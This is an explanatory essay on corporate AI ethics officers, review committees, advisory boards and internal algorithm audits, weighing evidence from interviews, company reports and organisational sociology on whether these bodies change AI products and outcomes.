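# Ethics officers, ethics committees and internal algorithm audits in companies: do they change AI outcomes?

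## What these bodies are and what counts as a changed outcome

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have appointed people and set up boards, committees and audits to judge whether their systems are ethically acceptable. These reviewers look for harm that ordinary quality testing tends to miss, such as a hiring model that ranks women lower or a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) compares a system that passes every engineering test but causes such harm to a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings, and argues that companies need a separate examination for such harm.

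Few laws, at least in the United States, have forced companies to set up such reviews. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) lists reputation, money and an organisation's own mission as the usual motives. Whether the reviewers change anything is in dispute. A changed outcome here means a difference in whether a company releases a system, how the system behaves, or what happens to people. A new policy or a published set of principles does not count.

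### Officers, teams, boards, committees and audits

An ethics officer is an employee whose job is to judge or advise on the ethics of the company's AI. Titles include chief ethicist, head of ethics and responsible AI lead. Some ethics officers can approve or reject systems. Hadley and her co-authors interviewed 17 technical staff at companies, public agencies, universities and non-profits in 2023, and four described one person with the power to approve algorithms. Interviewees liked that this arrangement was fast and made responsibility clear, but they worried about conflicts of interest, overwork and what happens when that person leaves.

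An in-house ethics team is a group of employees who research, test or advise on the ethics or fairness of the company's AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do such work. Many of those people said they had to fit their testing into timelines and budgets that the product teams set.

An advisory board is a panel, usually of outsiders, that gives the company advice it is free to ignore. A review committee is a standing internal body that staff must consult, or get approval from, before certain AI projects go ahead. Eight of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed had one. The members included privacy officers, statisticians, clinicians and lawyers, and five of the eight committees relied on volunteers. The finance committees and some of the health committees looked at every model, while others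 read only the documentation or looked only at what developers chose to bring them.

An internal audit is a company's structured examination of its own AI system against stated criteria, with written findings. In the version Raji and colleagues propose, a dedicated team of employees follows a product through its development and checks it against the company's declared principles. The documents produced at each stage together form the audit report. Accountants also use "internal audit" as the name of a department, and a company may have such a department that has never examined an algorithm.

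Outside auditors are not company employees. The company may pay for the audit, a law may require it, or the auditors may act without an invitation. They often see only the system's outputs, and often only after release, when the system has already affected users. Employees can inspect the training data and unfinished models, but they lack independence. Independence here means the degree to which reviewers' pay, jobs, information and right to speak are outside the control of the people they review.

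### Between the product team and the board of directors

Risk managers in banking and aviation use a standard model to decide where such functions belong in a company. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies it to AI companies. In this model, the managers who build a product also manage its risks. Risk, legal and compliance staff support and challenge those managers. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report directly to the board of directors. This reporting line matters because most directors work part-time and otherwise depend on what executives choose to tell them. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) sets out the same model for providers of AI services, with the board's audit committee examining whether it works.

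Ethics bodies fit the map loosely.

| Body | Usual position | Usual power |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics officer | Management, outside the product team | Advises; sometimes approves |
| In-house ethics team | Alongside product teams, under a research, policy or legal executive | Advises |
| Advisory board | Outside the hierarchy, attached to senior executives or directors | Advises |
| Review committee | Between the product team and release | Advises and delays; sometimes vetoes |
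| Internal audit | A team separate from the product team, reporting to executives or directors | Informs the release decision |

Schuett observes that ethics and safety teams at AI companies rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed the three-line model, but in 2022 Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies had adopted it. Schuett also found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk in the industries that do use it.

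Microsoft has one of the better-documented chains of oversight. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, "champions" inside the product groups help colleagues apply the company's rules, with support from leaders in each division. Above them, the company's president and its chief technology officer jointly lead a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents. Responsible AI leaders also brief a board committee. A central Office of Responsible AI reviews what Microsoft calls sensitive uses, meaning systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

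### What the reviewers are allowed to do

Five powers matter for an ethics body: to be informed, to advise, to delay, to veto and to publish. Its place on the organisation chart is weak evidence of which ones it has.

The weakest power is the right to be informed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy of the AI developer Anthropic under which the chief executive and a designated safety executive decide whether to deploy a model. Before going ahead, they share the decision with the directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The clause gives the trustees no vote on the decision. Almost all of these bodies can give advice, since one that couldn't would have little reason to meet.

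Reviewers can often delay a launch without being formally given that power, because a launch that needs their signature has to wait for their review. One finance employee told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk approvals were almost instant and complex ones took between two weeks and a month. A health employee said the process took more than a year for tools that work with electronic patient records.

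Five of the eight committees in that study could refuse a system, and all five were in health or finance. The committees at a technology company and a government body had no decision power, and neither did one of the health committees. Eight cases are too few to show how common such vetoes are in industry, particularly as the researchers sought out people likely to take part in such work. Still, the pattern is plausible, because banks and hospitals were used to seeking approval long before they had AI. A company's promise to stop does not give its reviewers a veto. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk under its rules for advanced models that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but the company itself judges what is sufficient.

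Institutional review boards, which must approve studies on human subjects before they begin, hold the best-known veto in research. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) treats them as a model for AI but warns that they protect only the people enrolled in a study and have no authority over harm to anyone else or over what others later do with the findings. A board with the same limits would have no authority over most harm from a commercial AI system.

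Few reviewers appear to have the power to publish, and those who also lack a veto can only try to persuade. Raji and her co-authors describe internal auditors as reporting mainly to colleagues, and one of Hadley's interviewees complained that audit papers are useless once lawyers have placed them under legal privilege.

### From 2014 to 2026

The history of these bodies begins with the ethics and safety board that Google agreed to set up when it bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. The public learned of the board through a leak, and The Guardian later reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to name its members or confirm that it had ever met. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a research unit on ethics and society. Legassick and Harding (2017) justified the unit in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, arguing that technologists must answer for the social effects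 of their work. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory board of eight people who were to meet four times that year, but cancelled it after barely more than a week (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Less public arrangements have lasted longer, such as Microsoft's sensitive-use reviewers, who have handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Among the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, the earlier ones mostly describe lone advocates who improvised, while those from 2023 onward describe dedicated posts, steering committees and internal audits. But the posts are not secure. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026 after less than a year, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). The same month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs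 in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described a plan to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared the team would lose its independence.

### Five steps from review to effect

For a review to help anyone, five things have to happen in order:

1. Reviewers find a problem.
2. They recommend a remedy.
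3. Managers decide whether to adopt it.
4. Engineers change the system, or the company withholds it.
5. People fare differently as a result.

One example is Copilot Health, a Microsoft service that answers medical questions using a person's own records. During a sensitive-use review, the product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks: the system might draw on unreliable sources, and it might answer before learning something important. A user who mentions calf pain, for instance, may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The team then adopted a published framework for ranking health sources, added answer cards by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments, and designed the system to ask follow-up questions. The product changed, but Microsoft's account ends with its release to selected American adults in May 2026, before anyone could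 know whether users made better decisions about their health.

Most published accounts of success report only the recommendation or the managers' decision. For the year to June 2026, Microsoft reports more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features, but its description of its release process does not include how many it refused. The committees that Hadley's team studied kept similar counts of reviews, approvals, registered tools and overdue findings. One counted the problems it caught before deployment. Another measured success by the absence of public failures, which concerns events outside the company but could also result from luck. Nobody the team interviewed could name a threshold for success.

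The sequence can fail at any step. An audit may produce ambiguous findings, which is why Raji and her co-authors want auditors to identify in advance who has the authority to act on them. Managers may have other priorities. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng's team reviewed mention that companies often put responsible AI work behind other development. Engineers can also make the change reviewers asked for without reducing the harm, if the reviewers misunderstood its cause.

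### What would have happened anyway

Even if every step did happen, it would still be unclear how much credit the reviewers deserve, because that depends on what would have happened without them.

A hypothetical example shows why changed outcomes are hard to count. A company's review committee examines 200 launches in a year, stops 4 and alters 30, so the company reports 34 interventions. Without the committee, the company would still have dropped 3 of the 4 stopped projects, two because customers had lost interest and one because the legal department objected. Engineers had already planned the same change to 12 of the 30 altered products. Another 7 got a new warning label that users ignored, and the same harm followed.

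| Invented figures | Stopped | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's count | 4 | 30 |
| Would have happened anyway | 3 | 12 |
| Changed, with the same harm | 0 | 7 |
| Left as the committee's effect | 1 | 11 |

The 34 interventions have shrunk to 12, and even that figure covers only the projects that reached the committee. If 6 teams described risky products as routine and never submitted them, the committee did nothing about those products, and its count leaves them out. The count can also understate the committee's effect, because teams that fear its questions may repair their products before submission. If 5 teams did this, their products would be among the 166 that passed untouched.

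Counting cases also treats them as equal, when the one project that the committee really stopped might have hurt more people than the 11 altered products together. The number that matters is the harm that would have occurred without the committee minus the harm that occurred with it. A company can observe part of the harm that occurred, but it can only estimate the harm that would have occurred without the committee, and neither the 4 nor the 30 is such an estimate.

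Real cases have the same ambiguity. Before releasing an image generator, a Microsoft team found that it sometimes drew children when a prompt only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Assessment teams reviewed the results at each release checkpoint. It is unclear whether the developers looked for the problem because they knew a checkpoint was coming or would have looked anyway.

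The usual remedy is to compare similar products with and without review, or the same company before and after it sets up a committee. Schuett cites a survey of chief audit executives at 37 multinational companies in Germany that compared audited and unaudited business units in the same firm. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. The design is sensible, but it measured what managers believed. The evidence on AI is even more limited. Of the 161 studies Deng's team collected, 106 used interviews and two used controlled experiments.

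One of Hadley's interviewees said that responsible AI staff are often among the first to lose their jobs, because the harm they prevent does not show up in performance figures.

There are three main views on whether these bodies change AI outcomes. The first is that they are mainly for show, either because companies use them to win trust or put off regulation (ethics washing) or because they exist on paper while daily work goes on as before (decoupling). If so, companies with ethics bodies should release much the same products as companies without them. The second view is that the bodies work when they have real powers, so results should improve as reviewers gain vetoes, information and protection from dismissal. The third is that outside pressure causes the changes, through laws, lawsuits, journalists, customers and protesting staff. In that case, changes should follow scandals and new rules,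 whatever powers the reviewers hold.

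## The view that they are mainly for show

Sceptics argue that companies set up ethics bodies to answer criticism or head off new laws. In their account, the companies choose the members, set the agenda, decide what reviewers see and pay for all of it. The companies also keep the work secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it made a difference. Sceptics conclude that these bodies improve a company's reputation more than its products.

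A philosophy blog post, *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), argues that companies typically refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits, and hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project. The post bases this on a general view of what capitalists want. Other sceptics have more specific evidence from the sociology of organisations, American civil rights law and interviews with people who do ethics work in Silicon Valley.

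Some sceptics accuse companies of deliberate ethics washing. Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) credits the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. It is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a polluting business look environmentally friendly. The older theory of decoupling doesn't require deception.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed in *Institutionalized Organizations* that modern organisations have so many departments, programmes and procedures because they adopt the structures that society considers proper. A firm with the right departments looks responsible, attracts support and is more likely to survive, whether or not those departments do any good. The standard explanation had been that these structures coordinate the work, but researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspections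 too vague to matter.

Sometimes the structure an organisation is expected to have gets in the way of its work. An easier course than refusing or reforming the structure is to keep it and let daily work depart from it. Refusing it would lose the organisation support, while admitting that it doesn't suit the work, or promising to reform, would discredit what the organisation has now. Keeping it works only as long as nobody looks closely, so managers avoid inspection and stop collecting data on results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as trustees and accrediting agencies go along with this because accepting credentials is easier than checking.

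Ethics review of AI fits the theory well. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where results are hard to judge, and harm that did not happen is among the hardest results to judge. A committee that counts completed reviews, much like a hospital that counts treatments, is measuring its activity rather than its results.

The theory is less damning than sceptics sometimes suggest. Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test, and took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They also thought the good faith inside such organisations was real. People who have publicly committed themselves to a structure often work informally to make things go well. An ethics officer with no formal power might still talk an engineer out of a bad design over lunch, an influence that the company's formal structure would not show.

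### Symbolic compliance with civil rights law

The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman developed the best-known account of how organisations decouple themselves from a law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but did not clearly define it. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, according to the summary of Edelman's 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*.

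Employers responded to civil rights and employment laws by creating procedures and offices. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that civil rights mandates had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, which encouraged employers to introduce formal protections for workers. Dobbin and Sutton found a similar pattern in 279 organisations, where new employment laws prompted employers to create personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments.

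Dobbin, in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a 2018 review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, reports that these structures often did little or nothing for equal opportunity and that some routinely backfired. Courts came to accept them anyway. Judges at first mentioned harassment grievance procedures only occasionally, then began to call them relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court approved them as a defence in certain harassment cases. Edelman uses the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what it requires.

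*When organizations rule* (2011), which Edelman co-wrote, tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more to employers' structures over time, and were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little clout. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* found that employers fared much better when judges treated the mere presence of such structures as a sign of fair treatment. Part of that difference may arise because judges are quicker to cite a grievance procedure when the employer already has the stronger case.

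This history gives sceptics reason to think that a symbolic body can be worse than none. Dobbin describes psychological research in which people became less likely to notice discrimination once an employer had announced measures against it. An AI ethics board could reassure customers and legislators in the same way. Dobbin also describes an even closer parallel, the response to the accounting scandals around 2000. After the collapse of Enron and other companies, Congress passed a law to hold executives responsible for fraud. Corporations proposed ethics codes, regulators endorsed them, and consultants wrote standard texts with no means of enforcement.

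Employers kept symbolic measures because the measures helped them in court, yet Dobbin concedes that they sometimes do promote opportunity.

### Bodies created to answer criticism

The sceptics' claim about motives has good support. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at established companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. Most were "ethics owners", the researchers' term for people whose job includes responsibility for ethics. Nearly all of them named outside pressure as a primary reason their roles existed, following scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 American election, biased facial recognition and tools built for the battlefield. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money".

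The researchers also attended ethics events in Silicon Valley, where speakers routinely presented ethics as the self-regulation that companies needed to stave off government rules. This is central to Wagner's case against corporate ethics, which describes ethics as the new "industry self-regulation". In one example, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company behaved. By Wagner's account, the panellist blamed the British government for the sharing of health data on 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Talking about ethics in this way can let a company avoid discussing whether it broke the law.

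Wagner also criticises governments. In 2018 the European Commission proposed to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asks why it did not simply enforce the charter. Nobody can sue under a voluntary guideline, even one based on rights, and the Commission had not specified what would lead it to legislate. The EU eventually passed binding rules in the AI Act of 2024, so any attempt to prevent regulation there at most delayed it.

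But an ethics committee set up for self-interested reasons may still have an effect. A company that wants to avoid scandals has a reason to let its committee stop products likely to cause one. The motive matters more for which harms the committee takes seriously. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies concentrate on avoiding the public disasters that have embarrassed their competitors, and copy one another's precautions. They may therefore all miss the same everyday harms that never make the news. On this evidence, reputation-driven review should do most to prevent scandals like Cambridge Analytica and least to prevent less visible harms, such as a scheduling tool that gives some workers worse shifts.

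Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed activists, scholars and people in industry, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics. This counts against generalizing about all corporate ethics bodies.

### Bodies under the company's control

In Metcalf and colleagues' interviews, companies controlled ethics staff mostly through ordinary incentives and rarely needed to order them to approve something. Companies rewarded employees for revenue, launches and clicks, while ethics owners struggled to get any measure of ethics into annual performance reviews. A senior research leader said colleagues would ignore an ethics process that felt like a roadblock "because they don't have to". An executive feared that a company following rules its competitors ignored would be "at a disadvantage".

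Ethics owners adapted to this by proposing only what they thought the market would allow. The researchers identify two other habits of thought that narrowed the agenda. One is faith in the industry's talent, which lets engineers decide which possible harms are realistic and dismiss the rest. The other is the belief that every problem has a technical solution, which turns ethics into a search for the right checklist or software tool. People may then think the ethical work is finished once they have completed the checklist.

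Green (2021) argues that the real conflict in technology ethics is over what "ethics" involves and who gets to define it. This is why control over a committee's agenda matters. If a committee may ask whether a facial recognition system is equally accurate for everyone, but not whether the company should sell it to the police, it can do its job honestly without addressing the main objection.

Procedures can also make people comfortable with danger. Metcalf and colleagues draw on Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly, and by doing so gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. The researchers fear something similar at technology companies, which, unlike NASA, have no agreed list of outcomes they must never risk. They report no AI product that went wrong in this way.

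Their interviews also contain some evidence against this view. One ethics owner at a business software company had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out objectionable customers. If the company used it to turn away paying customers, that would be a changed outcome, though the evidence is one employee's description of the job. The researchers thought it was too early to know whether such efforts would make companies more ethical. Their argument is about the obstacles, and they did not compare products reviewed by ethics owners with unreviewed ones.

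### Work that outsiders cannot check

Secrecy is the easiest of the sceptics' premises to establish, but it proves the least. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, which hides the successes of ethics review. Companies also tend to stay silent about biases their own researchers have found until someone outside exposes them, which hides its failures.

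Outsiders who see no effect therefore can't conclude that there was none. A company that withholds a harmful product has a reason to keep quiet about it, because announcing the decision means admitting that it built the product. The same secrecy should make outsiders suspicious of companies that ask for trust. Without evidence that an ethics board works, a legislator has no good reason to treat it as a substitute for a law, even if the board is excellent.

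Wagner suggests a way out that would not require companies to publish everything. A company with a serious approach, which Wagner calls "thick", would submit to independent outside oversight, and the overseers would not necessarily have to work in public. It would also:

- involve the people concerned early and regularly
- explain how it reaches its decisions
- justify its choice of values and keep to a stable list of them
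- refuse to let ethics replace human rights
- state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law

Wagner found that DeepMind's efforts and the European Commission's guidelines both failed to meet many of these six criteria. The criteria are useful because people can apply them case by case to judge whether an ethics effort is for show. But a company could meet all six and still release the same products.

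### Better for reputation than for products

Sceptics conclude that ethics officers, committees and audits do little to change results, but the direct evidence for this is limited. One engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Another compared corporate ethics to a cargo cult, in which people perform rituals in the hope of material rewards. These are informed opinions from insiders, but they come from a small group interviewed around 2018, when many of the ethics posts were new.

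Munn (2022) makes the most sweeping claim in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, though the article is about published principles. Munn argues that these principles are meaningless, because a word like "sustainability" is vague enough for the oil and gas industry to use it in promoting AI. They are also isolated, because engineers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry with a record of sexism and racism. Finally, they are toothless, because there is no penalty for breaking them.

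Munn cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told some software engineering students and professional developers to consider their profession's code of ethics. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed staff at five companies developing AI. All of them said that ethics was important but that their development practices did not take it into account.

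These findings are evidence against codes of ethics, but much weaker evidence against officers and committees. In the experiment, nobody checked the developers' decisions or could send them back, and officers and committees exist partly to do that checking. Munn recommends auditing as an alternative to principles, and cites the internal audit framework by Raji and colleagues as a promising example. Munn's complaint about toothlessness does apply to advisory boards, including the one Google cancelled in 2019, which would have had no power to veto or halt a project. The obvious remedy is to give reviewers more power, and Munn accepts that accountability must be backed by lawsuits, fines or bans.

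Munn also argues that principles are dangerous because they take money and expertise away from better work. That would be true if companies had a fixed budget for preventing harm, but not if they would otherwise have spent the money on something like advertising.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that disgust at corporate ethics has led some critics to treat moral philosophy as a public relations tool, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower theorising about practical problems. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing" and says these critics confuse ethics with the boards and self-regulatory schemes that use its name. Bietti understands ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people evaluate competing policies, including corporate self-regulation.

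This is a good defence of ethical reasoning, and the sceptics need it too, since they complain that companies do wrong and conceal it. But it doesn't justify ethics boards, because someone could accept everything Bietti says and still conclude, on ethical grounds, that a particular company should abolish its board and submit to a regulator.

A body set up for show may still come to affect daily work, a process sociologists call "recoupling". In Dobbin and Sutton's study, departments created to handle legal compliance drifted from that purpose, and managers came to justify them in purely economic terms. But this change in the reasons managers gave doesn't show whether workers were any safer or better treated.

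Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a small attempt to connect written rules with daily work. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. The company was already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but developers in a certified company don't necessarily know what the EU's AI Act requires of each product. Jarvers reduced the relevant parts of the act to 14 requirements and ran a workshop in which the developers compared them with their current practice, proposed ways to meet them and chose priorities. The researchers then tracked how three of the requirements were implemented.

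The developers gave priority to requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and regarded those meant for verification as box-ticking. So recoupling looks possible when staff can see who benefits, at least in a tiny company whose leaders had chosen to prepare for rules that did not yet apply to its products. But there is also reason to doubt that paperwork will solve the secrecy problem, because the developers took least seriously the duties that would let others check their work.

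### What should happen if the sceptics are right

If ethics bodies are mainly for show, we would expect companies to follow their advice when doing so makes little difference to the business, and to ignore it when it would mean giving up a launch or a large customer. Agreement in the easy cases is consistent with every theory, so the useful cases are those with money at stake, such as the ones involving OpenAI's expert council and the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers.

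If ethics bodies are mainly for show, we would also expect companies to dissolve those that become inconvenient. A closure alone is weak evidence of this, because technology companies often reorganise and cut teams to save money. The evidence is stronger if a team loses its staff soon after objecting to a product while comparable teams keep theirs.

If ethics review is mainly for show, some harmful products should turn out to have passed it, as Meta's rules for its chatbots did. But honest reviewers with real power can also miss a danger. To tell whether an approval was a mistake or a formality, one would need to know whether the reviewers noticed the problem and whether an objection would have changed the decision.

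Meyer and Rowan's theory also predicts that companies will avoid measuring what their reviewers achieve. Microsoft's published figures are consistent with this, since they give the number of reviews but not the number of refusals, although a company may also have commercial reasons to keep refusals private. The sceptics would have the most trouble explaining a company that repeatedly gave up revenue on its reviewers' advice without pressure from journalists, regulators or protesting employees.

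## The view that they work when they have real powers

Companies rarely publish cases in which their reviewers cost them money. The people who run responsible AI programmes say reviewers do much of their useful work while engineers are still designing a product, when changes are cheap and nobody outside the company has seen the fault. Governance researchers argue separately that a review body's effect depends on its powers, which companies can choose well or badly.

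### Repairs before release

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, gives the new version of the search engine Bing as an example in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*. The company received a new model from OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and immediately had testers probe it in its raw form. Staff then considered what could go wrong once they combined it with web search, including the tendency of such models to make up facts. By November they had worked out how to measure these problems and start reducing them. They addressed made-up facts mainly by basing the chatbot's answers on search results and linking to the websites. A small group of users tried the product only after this work.

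Microsoft gives a similar account of its first in-house image generator. The developers filtered explicit violence and child sexual abuse out of the training data, then tested the model with no safeguards switched on. It produced some harmful pictures when testers tried to trick it. The team turned on filters for prompts and images, tested again and added more detectors for the cases that still got through. Users of the finished generator cannot tell which faults it used to have.

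Leaders at other companies describe their jobs similarly. In Canadian Business' *‘All of a Sudden the Moment Is Here’*, Paula Goldman, chief ethical and humane use officer at the software company Salesforce, describes going through product plans with engineers and product managers to spot risks. Francesca Rossi, IBM's global AI ethics leader, says in IEEE Spectrum's *How to Avoid Ethical Red Flags in Your AI Projects* (2025) that projects with ethical red flags go through an internal review that "may lead to modifications".

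In Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), Rossi also says that the members of IBM's ethics board are the top people in its business divisions, so they can go back and implement what the board decides. According to IBM, a committee of senior leaders oversees the board and helps set how much risk the company will tolerate. This structure gives the board plenty of authority but little independence, since the people who run the product divisions help judge their own products.

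DeepMind has published one of the more detailed accounts of a decision that changed. The decision was how to share results from AlphaFold, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes a review committee that met every two weeks and sometimes suggested changing or slowing research. For AlphaFold, DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights. They persuaded the company to include low-confidence predictions, which it had considered leaving out, and advised on how to present the uncertainty. The committee then endorsed a free public release with clear confidence labels. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told TIME that the assessment had found that the benefits far outweighed the risks.

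This changed the outcome, because biologists received predictions they would not otherwise have had, along with a warning about which ones to distrust. But the change was easy for DeepMind to accept, since it made the release more generous and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues mention no lost revenue. DeepMind's scientists might also have asked biologists for advice without a committee. The case is therefore better evidence that early consultation can improve a product than that the committee could have stopped a release.

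If these accounts are typical, a list of scandals and dismissals leaves out most of what reviewers achieve. But outsiders can hardly test this, because the companies chose the examples and the public record would have the same gap if reviewers had changed nothing. Even insiders find it hard to judge what reviewers achieve. Moss and Metcalf, in *Ethics Owners*, report that the industry's usual metrics often cannot measure this work, and that companies have information only about their users, although their products also affect other people. Harvard Business Review's *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (2019) observes that a moral victory can look like a punishment while a questionable product earns big bonuses. Early testing also misses some problems, and Crampton says that Microsoft added further safeguards to Bing after the first users tried it.

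Confidential outside oversight of the kind Wagner proposes would make the claim easier to check if the company kept dated records of what reviewers asked for and what engineers changed. The start-up study by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos took some comparable precautions. An outside researcher helped run the workshop, an academic supervisor reviewed the methods, and the developers answered surveys before and after. Accounts from executives of large companies rarely come with such checks.

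### Choosing a board's tasks

Early review also depends on product teams' cooperation. The researcher Sanna Ali interviewed people who do ethics work in the industry. Stanford HAI reports that she found ethics teams had to build relationships with product teams to get anything done. Some products could be released without the ethics team's input. People who favour stronger ethics bodies want to replace this reliance on goodwill with rules.

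In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier discuss five choices a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They use "ethics board" for both advisory boards and review committees. They ask how each option could reduce harm to society, especially threats to many people's lives and safety. They reason from existing boards and corporate governance, and do not compare the results of boards with different designs.

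A board can take on one or more of six responsibilities.

| Responsibility | How it could reduce risk | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the directors | Argues against reckless research, partnerships or investors | Directors who care mainly about profit can ignore it |
| Oversee releases and publications | Acts while the company can still withhold a dangerous system | Needs expertise, resources and preferably binding decisions |
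| Support risk assessments | Points out missed hazards and commissions tests | Other teams may become less thorough because they rely on the board |
| Review risk management | Finds procedures that work only on paper | Takes much time and rare expertise, and may duplicate internal audit |
| Interpret ethics principles | Turns vague principles into rulings on particular projects | Achieves little if the principles are mainly publicity |
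| Receive whistleblowers' reports | Gives an engineer somewhere to go when a manager ignores a safety flaw | Staff must trust the board, and a badly handled case could make things worse |

Overseeing releases is the board's responsibility most directly connected to changing outcomes. Besides approving or refusing a release, the board can ask for a staged one, in which the company releases a smaller model first and larger ones only if it sees no serious misuse.

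### Inside or outside the company

Employees who sit on an internal board know whom to ask and understand how the company works. But senior managers can disband the board whenever they like, and members who oppose a profitable launch have little protection.

An external board is a separate legal body under contract to the company. Its members are freer to put the public's interests first, and it could serve several companies and build up expertise. But it takes longer to get information and to understand the company. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to accept one, because a board that can bind them would reduce their independence.

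Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, has an elaborate legal structure. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. The separation is limited because Meta appoints the trustees.

Members of either kind of board can sit in on project meetings. They learn more that way and get to know the staff, which helps if an employee later wants to report a problem. This makes the organisation more complicated, though, and probably only larger boards need it.

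### Members, votes and money

A board's survival can depend on who its first members are, as Google discovered in 2019. A company's directors can appoint them, or a special committee can take the time to search for them. If the board then picks its own new members, the company cannot gradually fill it with allies. Schuett and colleagues would let a member be removed only for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and only by a special majority. A member should never lose the post because of a decision on a product.

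The listed boards had between 7 and 22 members. Large boards can handle more cases and include more kinds of people, but their members find it harder to agree. On a small board, one member's conflict of interest matters more. Executives listen more readily to senior members, though junior people often do the actual work. A company may want famous members mainly for publicity.

The time members give is another trade-off. Axon's former board held two official meetings a year, enough to give general advice but hardly enough to examine a complicated product. Full-time members would understand the company better, but few qualified people could take the job. Axon paid $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, while members of Meta's board reportedly receive six-figure salaries. With higher pay, members can give the work more attention, but they may also be more reluctant to upset the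 company.

Voting rules can change a board's decision. If seven members of a ten-person board attend, a proposal needs six votes under a rule requiring a majority of all members, but only four under a rule requiring a majority of those present. Schuett and colleagues warn that demanding thresholds can bias a board towards inaction. The effect of inaction on the public depends on the default. A deadlocked board stops a product that needs its approval, but lets through one that goes ahead unless the board objects. It also matters who can call a meeting, since a board that meets only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency.

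An external ethics board's contract can make its decisions binding and set a penalty for ignoring them. It can also let the company's directors overturn a decision, for example by the same majority that the ethics board needed to reach it. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding decisions, Meta's, which decides about posts rather than the release of AI systems. The vetoes that Hadley's team found in health and finance presumably rest on internal rules. Boards without a veto still have some influence because they can publish their advice, their members can resign in protest, and employees or shareholders may take up the cause.

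A board also needs money and information. A company that funds a board directly can threaten to stop, so Meta funds its board through a trust, several years in advance. That board's budget was about $20 million a year. Information is harder to secure. The company may leave things out, send them late or bury them in long documents. Board members can talk to employees themselves, but this takes time, and whistleblowers may be too negative, just as managers may be too positive. Outside lawyers, auditors or academics can give a more objective view, but they are expensive and sometimes only repeat a check that the company has already commissioned.

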